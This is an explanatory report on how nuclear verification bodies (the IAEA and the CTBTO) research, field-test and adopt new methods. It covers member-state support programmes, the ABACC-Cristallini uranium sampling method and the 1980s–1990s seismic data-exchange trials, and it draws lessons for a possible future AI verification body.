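# How new verification technology is researched, field-tested and adopted, and what an AI verification body would need

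## Verification bodies and the stages between laboratory and routine use

Verification means checking whether a party keeps an agreement, by measurement, inspection or analysis of data. Two organisations in Vienna verify nuclear agreements worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) watches for nuclear explosions. Before either can put a new instrument into routine use, someone has to pay for the research, test the method at a real site and get it approved, which can take years.

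Agreements on artificial intelligence may one day need their own verification tools. They might require checks on how much compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) a developer had used, whether a data centre did only the work its owner reported, or whether a state had hidden a data centre. No international AI verification body exists.

### What the IAEA verifies

In the 1950s, some countries that exported reactors and uranium sent their own inspectors to check that the buyers used them peacefully, and the new IAEA gradually took over these visits (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020, *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*). The agency's first full set of rules, from 1961, covered only reactors below 100 megawatts of thermal power and the nuclear material in them. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT),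 in force since 1970, greatly expanded the agency's job by requiring each party without nuclear weapons to accept checks on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

The IAEA's "safeguards" are its measures for verifying that states do not use nuclear material and facilities for weapons. In 2024 the agency applied them for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

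The core of the work is accounting for declared material. A state reports how much uranium or plutonium it holds and where. Inspectors count items, weigh containers, take measurements and compare the results with the state's records. Between visits, cameras monitor the material, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. If the measured total differs from the records by more than measurement error can explain, the agency investigates.

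Undeclared activity is harder to verify because there is no list to check against. A state might build a facility and never report it, or misuse one that it did report. As an example of misuse, the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) describes a state that puts undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor, irradiates it to make plutonium and takes it out again. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the NPT requires of states without nuclear weapons, the agency therefore looks for missing declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state.

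For its first decades, the system was much better at accounting for declared material than at finding undeclared activities. In 1991, inspectors working in Iraq under a United Nations Security Council resolution uncovered a nuclear weapons programme that relied on activities Iraq had never declared. Mayhew's *Proactive or Reactive* traces the six years of consultation that followed, which ended in May 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol. This is the template for a voluntary supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access to more places. By June 2026, 140 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna. The mission added that the agency cannot give credible assurance that a state without a protocol is, as a whole, free of undeclared material and activities.

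Iran's case shows that verifying declared nuclear material is not always easier than detecting undeclared activity. In June 2025 the Director General of the IAEA (2025) reported on three locations where inspectors had found unexplained uranium particles. From the particles and other information, the agency had concluded that the sites belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) warned Iran that, without reports on certain declared facilities and access to them, it would be unable to conclude that no declared material had left peaceful use. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. The agency could not vouch for the declared stockpile because it lacked access, which no instrument can supply.

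### What the Board of Governors decides

The IAEA has two policymaking organs: the General Conference, where all member states sit, and the smaller Board of Governors. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) recounts seven decades of haggling among states over the Board's composition. The Board now has 35 members, eleven of them elected in September 2025. It examines the agency's programme and budget and makes recommendations on them to the General Conference (OGN News, *Saudi Arabia elected to IAEA Board of Governors*, 2025).

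The Board also approves safeguards agreements and rules on compliance. Carlson and colleagues explain that if the Director General reports a breach and the Board agrees, the Board calls on the state to remedy it and informs the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. These are political decisions that states take by vote. Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026) reported that on 10 June 2026 the Board voted 21 to three, with ten abstentions, to tell Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

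How quickly the IAEA can adopt a new inspection method depends largely on whether it already has the legal right to use it. In June 1995 the agency's permanent staff, the secretariat, brought the Board a package of new measures in two parts. One part contained measures the secretariat believed it could carry out under existing agreements, and the Board simply took note of the plan and urged states to cooperate. The other part needed new legal authority and had to wait for the Model Additional Protocol two years later.

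Many decisions never reach the Board. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how a team of specialists writes the safeguards plan for an individual state, several levels of management review it, and the Deputy Director General for Safeguards approves it.

### The test-ban treaty and its preparatory organisation

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in September 1996, and by November 2025, 187 states had signed it and 178 had ratified it (CTBTO, 2025). It is still not in force because it takes effect only 180 days after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it, so any one of those states can prevent it from taking effect.

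The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs to enter into force. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, lists India, North Korea and Pakistan as not having signed, and China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States as having signed but not ratified. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify.

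The treaty requires the verification system to be ready on the day of entry into force, so in November 1996 the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission to build it in advance. The organisation in Vienna known as the CTBTO is this commission and its staff. The treaty will create the permanent body only when it takes effect.

The commission's largest project is the International Monitoring System, a network that detects explosions by measuring vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The network is planned to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The commission had certified 293 of the stations by the end of 2025, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It operates the network provisionally through arrangements with the host states.

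An on-site inspection is a search on the ground for evidence of a nuclear explosion. No state can request one until the treaty is in force, and an Executive Council will then have to approve each request. For now the commission can develop equipment, train people and rehearse. The latest rehearsal began in Namibia on 10 October 2026 with about 250 participants, as Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reported.

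### Missed detection and false alarm

Any method that looks for violations can make two kinds of error: missed detections, as when a smoke alarm stays silent during a fire, and false alarms, as when burnt toast sets it off. Making the alarm more sensitive reduces the chance of missing a fire but causes more false alarms. Only a better sensor or a second kind of evidence can reduce both errors.

The IAEA's glossary uses β for the probability of missing a diversion and α for the probability of concluding that material is missing when none is. The agency generally sets α very low, for example at 1%, because a false alarm casts suspicion on a state that has done nothing wrong. Even so, a 1% rate would produce about ten false alarms among 1,000 accounts with no material missing. An inspectorate therefore also needs a way to resolve alarms, such as measuring the material again.

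Missed detections also determine how much work inspectors must do. They rarely have time to measure every container in a store, so they pick some at random. The basic formula for the number to pick is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up,

where N is the number of containers and D is the smallest number a cheat would have to tamper with to obtain the amount of material that the inspectors worry about. Suppose a store holds 100 containers and the cheat must empty at least five. To keep the chance of missing all five down to 10%, the inspectors must check 37 containers. If they can live with a 50% chance, 13 will do. The formula assumes that measuring an emptied container always exposes it. Where the instrument is less reliable, the inspectors have to combine several measurement methods.

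All this works because N is known. For an undeclared facility, nobody knows how many places there are to search, so a probability of detection is much harder to state or defend. This matters for any trial of a method meant to find hidden activity, because a good result at a known site provides little evidence about the odds of choosing the right site in the first place.

### Six stages from need to routine use

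The development of a new method can be divided into six stages. This is a simplification, and methods sometimes move backwards, but it helps in judging how far a technique has progressed.

| Stage | Question | Evidence that lets the method move on |
|---|---|---|
| Stated need | What can inspectors not check well enough today? | A written requirement: what to find, at what kind of site, within what limits on cost and intrusion |
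| Research | Could any measurable effect reveal it? | Theory or early experiments that show a signal distinct from the background |
| Laboratory demonstration | Does a working version detect it under controlled conditions? | Repeated tests on known samples, with rates of missed detection and false alarm |
| Field trial | Does it work at a real site, and what does it detect there? | Results from real sites, failures included, with the time, cost and access they took |
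| Approval | May inspectors use it, where, and under what procedure? | A decision by whoever holds the technical or legal authority |
| Routine use | Does it keep working in the hands of ordinary inspectors? | Performance records that justify keeping, changing or withdrawing it |

A verification body can state what it needs well before the facilities it will inspect exist. With help from national support programmes, the IAEA is already studying safeguards for molten salt reactors, floating reactors and underground repositories, while designers can still change the plans.

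The tests between the laboratory and the field are more practical, and a detector that performs very well in the laboratory can fail any of them. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA evaluates whether new equipment meets its specifications, whether it is reliable, whether it survives transport and, above all, whether inspectors can use it inside nuclear facilities.

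The IAEA splits technical approval into two steps. Validation confirms that an instrument has the features its design calls for and works safely and securely. Authorization then confirms that its results are useful for verification. As part of authorization, IAEA staff or outside experts probe the equipment for security weaknesses. Most scientific instruments never undergo such a test, but a safeguards instrument needs one because it may spend months unattended in a building whose owner has a motive to falsify its readings.

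Approval can also be limited to one technique at one type of reactor in one country. In the year to June 2025, for example, the IAEA approved a procedure for regularly sending safeguards data off-site from the United Arab Emirates' light-water reactors.

The CTBTO certifies a monitoring station once it meets the technical specifications and performance criteria, and reviews the certification whenever a renovation or equipment change significantly affects what the station can detect. In 2025 it revalidated ten stations and one system for measuring radioactive gases.

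*Developing equipment for safeguards use by the IAEA*, a 1983 survey of projects under the American support programme, found that many new instruments had taken "a surprisingly long time" to reach routine use. The most helpful steps had been completing field tests in which all the interested parties took part and providing technical support while the agency was buying the equipment. The survey covered only one country's programme, so its findings may not apply to every instrument. Still, purchasing is easy to leave out of a research plan, and a prototype that nobody can manufacture or repair will not reach routine use.

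### Detection, capability and permission

Laboratory demonstrations and field trials provide evidence that a verification method detects something. A field trial tests the method at a real site, but it can succeed with the inventors running it, which leaves open whether an organisation could do the same with its own staff, at short notice, in an unfamiliar country. People often call a method "proven" when they have only one part of this evidence.

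An organisation needs a field exercise, which rehearses a whole inspection, to learn whether its people, equipment and procedures work together. The CTBTO's exercise in Namibia required about 150 tonnes of equipment, a temporary base, and surrogate inspectors nominated by signatory states. Small lapses in the field can invalidate good laboratory work. If an inspector brings in a speck of dust on a sleeve, for example, a laboratory may identify uranium in it, but the finding is worthless.

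Permission to use a technique is separate from its technical readiness and can come much later. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 provides for wide-area environmental sampling, which means collecting air, water, soil or plants across a large region to look for traces of undeclared nuclear activity. But the IAEA may not seek access for this purpose until its Board has approved the technique and the procedures for using it, and the agency has consulted the state concerned. Similarly, the CTBTO would have no right to carry out on-site inspections even if its instruments and rehearsals were faultless, because the test ban treaty cannot enter into force until nine more governments ratify it.

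## National support programmes for IAEA research, 1969 to 2026

The IAEA analyses inspectors' samples in its own laboratory near Vienna, but it does little of the research that leads to new instruments. National governments do most of that work through Member State Support Programmes. These programmes give the agency research, equipment, test sites, training or experts in addition to its regular budget, to which all member states must contribute. Massimo Aparo, the agency's head of safeguards, wrote in the foreword to the IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2020–2021* (2020) that the agency had no dedicated budget for research and development, and no specialised facilities of its own for training new inspectors or testing new technology in the field.

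### Why states kept the research

At first the agency relied on whatever safeguards research scientific institutions in member states happened to be doing. More organised work began in the late 1960s, when the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States formed a safeguards group and the Karlsruhe research institute in West Germany started a safeguards project. Kurihara explained in *Role of support programmes in safeguards* (1988) that member states limited the agency's research money and staff because they believed its job was to inspect. Kurihara ran the IAEA division for technical development at the time, so this is an insider's account, and it is mostly approving.

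The NPT increased the need for research. A committee of the Board of Governors drew up the treaty's model safeguards agreement in 1970 and 1971, and its members recognised during the talks that the agency would need better methods. The Board decided that member states' facilities could meet this need better than a new in-house laboratory. One advantage was that states owned the reactors, enrichment plants and plutonium stores where new instruments had to be tested. A laboratory in Vienna could have built a detector for spent fuel, but it would still have had to ask a government for access to a spent fuel pond to test it.

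Governments had their own reasons to take part. A state that hosted tests could prepare its plants for measures the IAEA was about to introduce, check that the equipment met its safety rules, and warn the agency early about anything that would not work in a particular building. Kurihara rightly counts all this as a benefit, but it also means that the states under inspection help to design the instruments used to inspect them.

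The United States started the first support programme, in 1976 according to Kurihara and in 1977 according to the IAEA's web page *Member States Support Programmes*. Canada and West Germany followed by 1978. By the end of 1987 there were 12 programmes, including one from the Soviet Union and one from Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation. Each began with an exchange of letters between the donor and the IAEA's Director General, which was much simpler than negotiating a treaty.

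By 1988, according to Kurihara, the programmes had developed, tested, improved or documented virtually all the equipment the safeguards department used. One programme had produced the HM-4, a pistol-shaped, battery-powered gamma-ray monitor that inspectors carried to check uranium that had not yet been in a reactor. Another had helped develop the neutron counter the agency used most widely for plutonium.

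### The programmes in numbers

The 12 programmes of 1988 had 270 active tasks. Of these, 100 were about measuring nuclear material, 55 about cameras, seals and similar equipment, 28 about training, and only 12 about handling information. Kurihara put recent spending at roughly $12–14 million a year, but warned that no precise figure was possible because the programmes were financed and run so differently. This estimate works out to about $50,000 per task per year.

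The number of programmes has doubled since then. There were 21 in January 2020 and 22 in 2022, and there are now 24, according to the IAEA's website. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists programmes from 23 states and the European Commission. Norway and the United Arab Emirates have joined since 2022. Italy, which started a programme in 1985, is no longer on the list.

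The number of tasks has hardly changed, with the IAEA counting 281 in the year to June 2025, but there are now more programmes, so the average per programme has fallen from about 22 to about 12. This does not show that donors are doing less, because a task can be a short study or a ten-year instrument project, and the agency may not have divided work into tasks the same way throughout.

A current equivalent of Kurihara's spending figure is hard to find, partly because much of the support is in kind. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* gives examples of support that the agency cannot easily add up: equipment and software from national research, the use of nuclear facilities for tests, and the work of outside experts.

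The agency does publish the cost of planned safeguards work that its regular budget leaves unfunded, which was €45.7 million for 2018–2019, €65.6 million for 2020–2021 and €69.1 million for 2022–2023. These sums are shortfalls over two years, so comparing them with Kurihara's $12–14 million a year would not show whether donors have become more generous. The IAEA's budget for 2026–2027 again includes activities that the regular budget does not cover.

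### From a stated need to a working instrument

The IAEA tells donors what it needs through two kinds of plan. The longer-term one began in 2012 as a research and development plan. The agency renamed it in 2022 because by then it needed donors' money and staff as well as their research. The second, the Development and Implementation Support Programme, appears every two years and turns the general needs into specific projects. The 2022–2023 edition contained 26 projects, ranging from satellite imagery to radiation safety.

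To draw up the longer-term plan, the safeguards department asks all its divisions what they cannot do well enough. For the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2022), this produced a list of some 140 capabilities. Managers and specialists ranked them by five criteria:

- how much the capability would help to detect violations;
- how much time or money it would save;
- whether the benefit justified the effort;
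- how serious a problem it would solve;
- how soon the agency needed it.

The plan had 15 top priorities. The IAEA (2024) revised that list halfway through the plan's life, and the 2026 edition has 17. The plan describes the result the agency wants and leaves the method open, so that a laboratory can propose a solution the agency had not thought of.

IAEA staff begin each task by writing a proposal. Once the safeguards department approves it, a small coordination team sends it to the support programmes that might take it on. If a state accepts, the IAEA appoints a task officer and the state names a contact person. They meet and agree a plan, and then a laboratory in the donor country typically does the technical work. Both sides write progress reports and discuss them at a review meeting at least once a year. Once the task meets its objective, the task officer reports on the outcome, the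 lessons learned and how the department is using the result.

Many projects take longer than planned. In its 2020–2021 programme, the IAEA reported on the previous two years' outputs using six standard labels, including "delayed", "on hold" and "cancelled". Even after a task is finished, authorisation, purchasing and training remain.

One instrument that has been through this process is a floating robot for checking spent fuel. Used fuel rods stored under water give off a faint blue glow, Cherenkov light, which inspectors can see with a special viewer. The agency already owned 25 such viewers at the end of 1987. Inspectors can use the glow to confirm that the fuel is there, but a cheat might remove only some of the rods from a fuel assembly. Inspectors call this a partial defect, and it is much harder to spot than a missing assembly.

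The Robotized Cherenkov Viewing Device moves across the surface of the pond and works partly on its own. It makes the check more accurate and reduces the time people spend near the radiation. The Swedish and Finnish support programmes backed tests at several nuclear facilities. By June 2025, after those tests, the IAEA had authorised the robot for partial-defect checks and used it at several ponds. The Australian programme developed computer-vision software so that the robot could do more without an operator. Partial-defect checks with the next version were still among the agency's top priorities in January 2026, so development has continued after authorisation.

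### Cost-free experts and borrowed plants

Support programmes also supply cost-free experts, specialists who work at the IAEA at a member state's expense. By 1988 states had provided such experts in every area of safeguards, and Kurihara wanted more because the agency's staff had too little time to manage the programmes. The IAEA says on its website that donors benefit too, because a posting in Vienna develops their specialists' skills.

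The agency is also seeking donor money to create up to 20 junior posts through TechTrack, a recruitment scheme it started in 2024. Donor support is a cheap way for an organisation with a tight budget to bring in skills, but experts on loan eventually leave. The agency's 2026 plan lists retaining knowledge when staff leave as one of its needs.

Training also depends on donors. Inspectors need hands-on practice to learn to measure plutonium or find their way around an enrichment plant. Of the 78 courses the safeguards department held for its staff in the year to June 2025, 34 took place away from headquarters, mostly at nuclear facilities in member states. More than 60 support-programme tasks concerned training.

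### The Cristallini method, 2007 to 2026

A new technique can take a long time to be adopted even when it works, as the history of a sampling method from South America shows. The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) inspects nuclear facilities in the two countries jointly with the IAEA. At Brazil's centrifuge enrichment plants, inspectors sample uranium hexafluoride, the compound that plants feed through the centrifuges as a gas, to determine its enrichment, or the share of its uranium that is uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, fuel for most power reactors 3–5% and weapons material usually around 90%. If a sample is more enriched than the operator declared, inspectors treat the discrepancy as serious and ask the operator to explain it.

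The usual way to sample uranium hexafluoride is to cool a metal cylinder with liquid nitrogen so that the gas freezes inside it. The cylinder then has to go to a laboratory, and uranium hexafluoride is hazardous to transport because it reacts with moisture in the air to form a toxic, corrosive acid. ABACC's *Development of the Method* gives the difficulty of transporting samples as the reason for seeking an alternative. ABACC's technical staff developed one with the Argentine chemist Osvaldo Cristallini and laboratories in Argentina and Brazil.

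In the ABACC-Cristallini method, the gas flows into a small plastic tube filled with pellets of alumina (aluminium oxide). The pellets capture the uranium hexafluoride and turn it into uranyl fluoride, a solid that is easier and safer to ship. This turns the pellets from white to yellow, so the inspector can see through the translucent tube when there is enough. The pellets hold up to a few hundred milligrams, according to *UF6 Sampling Method Using Alumina* (Galdoz, Esteban and colleagues, 2008). At the laboratory, chemists wash the uranium off the pellets and measure it.

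By 2007, ABACC had presented the method and compared it with traditional sampling on real samples from enrichment plants, finding no loss of accuracy. The method needed wider testing to become acceptable to the IAEA. Brazil and Argentina each took on a task under their support programmes, and ABACC also worked with the US Department of Energy's New Brunswick Laboratory, which specialised in nuclear reference materials. The aim, according to *Qualification for Safeguards of the Sampling of UF6 using Alumina*, was to use the method "in place of some or most" of the traditional sampling.

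The main trial began in October 2015, eight years after the 2007 presentation. *Qualification for Safeguards Purposes of UF6 Sampling using Alumina* (Esteban, Gautier and colleagues, 2017) reports that seven laboratories took part, in Argentina, Austria (the IAEA's own laboratory), Belgium, Brazil, France, Germany and the United States. The organisers used four batches of uranium hexafluoride whose composition was known very precisely, containing 0.21%, 0.72%, 3.3% and 4.2% uranium-235. They sampled each batch both with alumina pellets and by reacting the gas directly with water, a standard laboratory procedure. Each laboratory was to receive two samples of each kind from each batch, but one reported on only one batch.

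The question was whether the pellets changed the measured ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238. Two measurements of the same thing never agree exactly, so most of the comparisons used a t-test, which sets the gap between the two methods against ordinary scatter:

t = (m_A − m_D) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_D²/n_D)

Here m is the average result, s the standard deviation and n the number of measurements, for alumina (A) and direct reaction with water (D). A large value of t, positive or negative, means the averages differ by more than scatter alone would usually produce. Most comparisons showed no significant difference.

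Two laboratories also used the double-spike technique, in which the analyst adds two other uranium isotopes in a known proportion and uses them to correct for distortion inside the instrument. This improves precision by a factor of about five to ten, and these measurements did reveal small differences. The second and third columns of the table are percentages of the isotope ratio. The third shows the uncertainty that the IAEA's international target values allow for such a measurement.

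| Uranium-235 in the batch | Difference found with the double spike | Target uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21% | 0.017% | 0.70% |
| 0.72% | 0.008% | 0.28% |
| 3.3% | not significant | 0.14% |
| 4.2% | not measured | 0.14% |

Two laboratories using other techniques found significant differences of about 0.015–0.02% for the most enriched batch. The pellets also gave the higher result in 27 of 31 comparisons. Esteban and colleagues put the probability of such a lopsided result at less than 0.04% if the two methods were equivalent. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because 11 of the 31 comparisons came from one laboratory that measured its samples in three different ways. But the double-spike results point in the same direction, and the cause was still unknown when the results were published in 2017.

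A bias of 0.02% hardly matters to an inspector. If a plant declares 4.2% enrichment and the sample contains exactly that, the reading would be 4.2008%. Esteban and colleagues concluded that the method was suitable for safeguards and suggested adding 0.01–0.02% to the stated uncertainty of future measurements. Several of the method's inventors co-wrote the paper, but testing by seven laboratories with different instruments was a good check on their work. Because ABACC prepared the test samples itself under controlled conditions, the trial could not show how well ordinary inspectors would do with the tubes in a working plant.

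The standards organisation ASTM (2019) then published a standard procedure based on the ABACC-Cristallini method on 1 June 2019, and replaced it in January 2026 with *Standard Practice for Sampling Gaseous Uranium Hexafluoride using Alumina Pellets* (2026). The standard lets any laboratory or plant follow the same steps, but does not oblige the IAEA to use them. In the year to June 2025, the agency was continuing "in-field verification activities" for the method in three states.

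Eighteen years after its developers presented it, the method has passed its laboratory tests, has a standard and is in use in the field, though inspectors have apparently not yet switched to it everywhere. Nothing in the published history suggests a serious technical failure. Much of the time passed between campaigns, when work on a method with no single owner and no fixed budget can easily be delayed.

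### What the agency gains and what it risks

The strongest argument for support programmes is that they give the IAEA access to facilities it would not get with money alone, such as an enrichment plant, a pond of spent fuel or seven laboratories able to measure uranium to a few parts in 10,000. States already have these, and they also opened sites for the environmental-sampling trials of 1993 to 1995.

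The drawback is that donors choose what to support. The IAEA can rank its needs, but a proposal that no government accepts cannot proceed unless the agency finds the money itself. Computing is the clearest case. Equipment was once the safeguards department's largest expense after staff, but by 2022 information technology had taken its place, and the department described its reliance on outside money as most acute there. It writes much of its software in-house, partly to protect the confidential information that states give it. A foreign laboratory cannot maintain a secret database as easily as it can design a neutron counter and ship it to Vienna, so the agency needs money and staff for this work every year.

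Replacing old equipment raises the same difficulty. In June 2025 the department had about 55,600 registered items in use, which had cost it more than €259 million. It expects that, from the late 2020s, replacing them will cost more than it has received in the past.

Kurihara reported that in 1988 the IAEA had more than 200 surveillance units, each built around a pair of Minolta film cameras that the manufacturer had just stopped making. Several support programmes were working hard on a replacement, and Kurihara expected a suitable television system within two or three years. Relying on support programmes had the advantage that engineers from several countries took up the problem at once, but inspectors had to use discontinued cameras until these outside teams delivered something better.

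Running many small partnerships also takes time. Kurihara listed 14 review meetings with individual programmes in 1987 and thought this was already too many for an agency whose budget was not growing. Suggestions at the time included fewer meetings, fewer tasks that tied up IAEA staff, and more cooperation between programmes. Donors could also have taken projects further on their own by arranging field tests, writing manuals and finding manufacturers. The burden remains. In the year to June 2025, the agency held 41 meetings with 22 programmes for roughly the same number of tasks, although some were online and so cheaper than meetings that required travel.

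Donors also bring their own interests. In the United States, the national laboratories do much of the work and an office at Brookhaven National Laboratory coordinates it, according to the American Nuclear Society. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission helps the IAEA through a group drawn from several US government bodies, but it also has a duty to speak for the companies it licenses, which want to protect commercial secrets and keep inspections from disrupting their plants. These concerns are fair, and plants would probably not admit an instrument that ignored them. Still, an inspectorate has to be sure that a donor has not built a weakness into the equipment, so the security tests before authorisation also need to check for this.

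The IAEA promises new donors "No annual commitments" on its website, but in the 2026 plan Aparo writes that sustained and predictable support is "not optional". A government may join more readily if it can leave at any time, but the agency cannot plan a laboratory around money that may stop next year.

In response, the agency is asking some programmes to become "sustaining donors", which would fund a particular area, such as training or laboratories, over a longer period. It is also considering a fund that could accept money, services or equipment from private companies. The fund would make the agency less dependent on any one government, but it might create conflicts of interest if the donors included companies whose plants the IAEA inspects, or suppliers hoping to sell it equipment.

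Funding research from the regular budget would be steadier, but it would run into a long-standing argument about what the agency is for. Many states joined for help with nuclear power, medicine and farming, which the IAEA calls technical cooperation. Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained in July that safeguards already take too much of the regular budget and leave technical cooperation dependent on voluntary contributions. Iran has an obvious interest in weaker inspections, given its own dispute with the agency, but a state with no such motive could reasonably ask why instruments for inspectors should have guaranteed funding when cancer treatment does not.

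### US funding in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, on his first day back in office, President Trump froze US foreign aid for 90 days. The freeze showed the risk of relying on voluntary funding. It suspended two programmes that help the IAEA's inspectors, according to a New York Times article excerpted in SEJ's *Atomic Detectives Who Inspect Iran Sites Are Affected by Trump Aid Freeze*. One of them had resumed by the time the article appeared in March.

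According to a summary of the article by the news site RBC-Ukraine, the two programmes helped recruit and train inspectors and supplied equipment, including advanced laboratory devices for analysing samples. The State Department replied that "certain U.S. assistance" to IAEA inspections was continuing, including inspections in Iran. The IAEA declined to comment. Some experts feared that the disruption would drive skilled people out of the field. That could do more lasting damage than a few months without money, because a laboratory may not be able to rehire specialists who have found other jobs.

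The episode shows how quickly the largest partners can change course, but it did not end American support. In the year to June 2025, the US support programme handed the IAEA a system that measures uranium in cylinders at enrichment plants without an inspector present. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* still describes a strong and long-established partnership with the agency.

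The wider budget is less encouraging. For 2027, the Trump administration asked Congress for $37.79 billion for the State Department and related programmes, 26.8% less than Congress provided for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs*. That total also covers embassies, military assistance and humanitarian aid, so we cannot tell from it how much funding safeguards support would lose.

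## Monitoring trials before and after the test-ban treaty, 1976 to 2010

The IAEA's support programmes serve an inspectorate that already has a legal right to inspect. By contrast, seismologists started testing a global network for monitoring nuclear explosions in 1980, 16 years before governments finished the test-ban treaty it would serve. Researchers are similarly working on AI verification before any agreement exists.

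### The Group of Scientific Experts

If several stations record when the vibrations from an underground explosion arrive, analysts can work out where and when it happened. Countries have to share their data to monitor the whole world this way.

In 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva and discussed a network of about 170 control posts, which was never built. More meetings followed until 1973. In *The GSE Story*, Console (2025) writes that two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, had by then concluded that occasional meetings would lead to nothing concrete and that the experts needed a lasting group with a political mandate. Console was an Italian member of the group that resulted.

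The disarmament forum in Geneva, now called the Conference on Disarmament, created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. Governments appointed its members, and it adopted its reports by consensus. In 1978 it proposed a system made up of more than 50 seismic stations, a telex network that weather services already used, and international centres to combine the data.

The group distinguished two levels of data. Level I data were brief summaries of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength. Level II data were mainly waveforms, the recordings of the ground's motion, which took up far more space. After two small trial exchanges of Level I data in 1980 and 1981, the group ran three large technical tests, GSETT-1, GSETT-2 and GSETT-3.

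| Test | Full-scale operation | Countries | Stations | Data exchanged | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1 | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 37 | 75 | Summaries | 3 |
| GSETT-2 | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | 34 | 60 | Summaries and waveforms | 4 |
| GSETT-3 | 1 January 1995 to 20 February 2000 | 60 by August 1996 | 133 by August 1996 | Waveforms, continuous or on request | 1 |

### GSETT-1: lost messages

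In 1984 the Conference could not agree on a mandate for a committee to consider a test ban, but the experts went ahead with their trial. Countries on both sides of the Cold War sent data to experimental centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, which compiled lists of seismic events and sent them to the participants.

The Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) reports that 74% of the messages reached the data centres at first, and 83% after the centres asked for missing messages to be resent. The share was 96% for Europe and 40% for Peru, although Peru's figure is based on only 33 messages.

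The group thought poor organisation was probably the largest cause. Some countries announced their participation late or put the wrong headers on their messages. The weather network's switching centres needed four to six weeks to act on a change, but the test allowed only two weeks for preparation. Countries that had given proper notice got 88% of their messages through in the end. A few could send almost nothing, and nobody found out why.

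The work at the stations was also heavier than expected. Most analysts still measured signals from analogue recordings, and many staff typed messages by hand or fed them in on punched tape. Quarry blasts and small local earthquakes swamped some stations. The station at Scott Base in Antarctica tracked 1,044 eruptions of Mount Erebus during the test.

Weekly reports from participants, which were not in the original plan, became one of the best remedies. The test's coordinator, Peter McGregor of Australia, received them and used them to find bottlenecks, some of which he cleared by telex. The group recommended making these reports compulsory, allowing at least six weeks for preparation, and equipping stations with digital recorders. Laboratory tests would probably have missed most of these faults, because they arose between institutions that had never had to work together on this scale.

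The test did not bring governments any closer to a treaty. The Conference on Disarmament (1986) recorded that in March 1986 some delegations held that the group's work was organically linked to progress on a test ban, while others wanted to keep questions about a test ban out of a technical body. They could still agree on how many messages had arrived, because agreeing on that did not commit any of them to a position.

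### GSETT-2: four centres, four answers

The second test added waveform data, a fourth data centre in Canberra, and satellite and computer links alongside the weather network. Communications improved greatly. According to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), fewer than 2% of the 36,000 messages contained format errors. But about a fifth of the 65,000 reported signals missed the deadline, and the centres received more than 3,000 duplicate messages. They usually issued their final lists of events a day or two after the seven-day target.

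Coverage was also uneven. About half the stations were in or around Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts, while Africa and South America had few stations. The centres could find no matching event for more than half the signals, partly because countries reported so much small local activity.

The more serious problem was that the centres often disagreed. Only about 40% of the events in the final lists had been reported by all four centres, and about 60% by at least three. For the rest, at least two centres had reported nothing. In a dispute under a treaty, an accused state could have pointed to a centre that had reported no explosion.

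North and Stead explain in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* that the experts came to prefer a single centre because reconciling the four sets of results was so complicated. A single centre would give every state the same list of events but would also remove an independent check on the analysis.

### GSETT-3: a working prototype

By the time the group planned its third test, rapid political change had removed long-standing objections to sharing continuous waveforms. The group decided on the test in 1993, and treaty negotiations began in January 1994. One of the test's main aims was to give the negotiators timely technical information, according to *Norway's NDC* (Mykkeltveit and Baadshaug, 1996).

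A single prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia, collected the data. By August 1996 the test had used 43 primary stations, which sent data continuously, and 90 auxiliary stations, which sent data on request. *NORSAR's contributions to increased participation in GSETT-3* (Mykkeltveit, 1996) describes how NORSAR, Norway's seismic research organisation, helped other countries connect their stations.

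At first the centre worked seven days a week and published a reviewed list of events within 48 hours. A database failure left a gap from 8 to 14 May 1995, the only days without a list in more than five years. In June 1996 the analysts moved to a five-day week, and the delay grew to as much as 120 hours.

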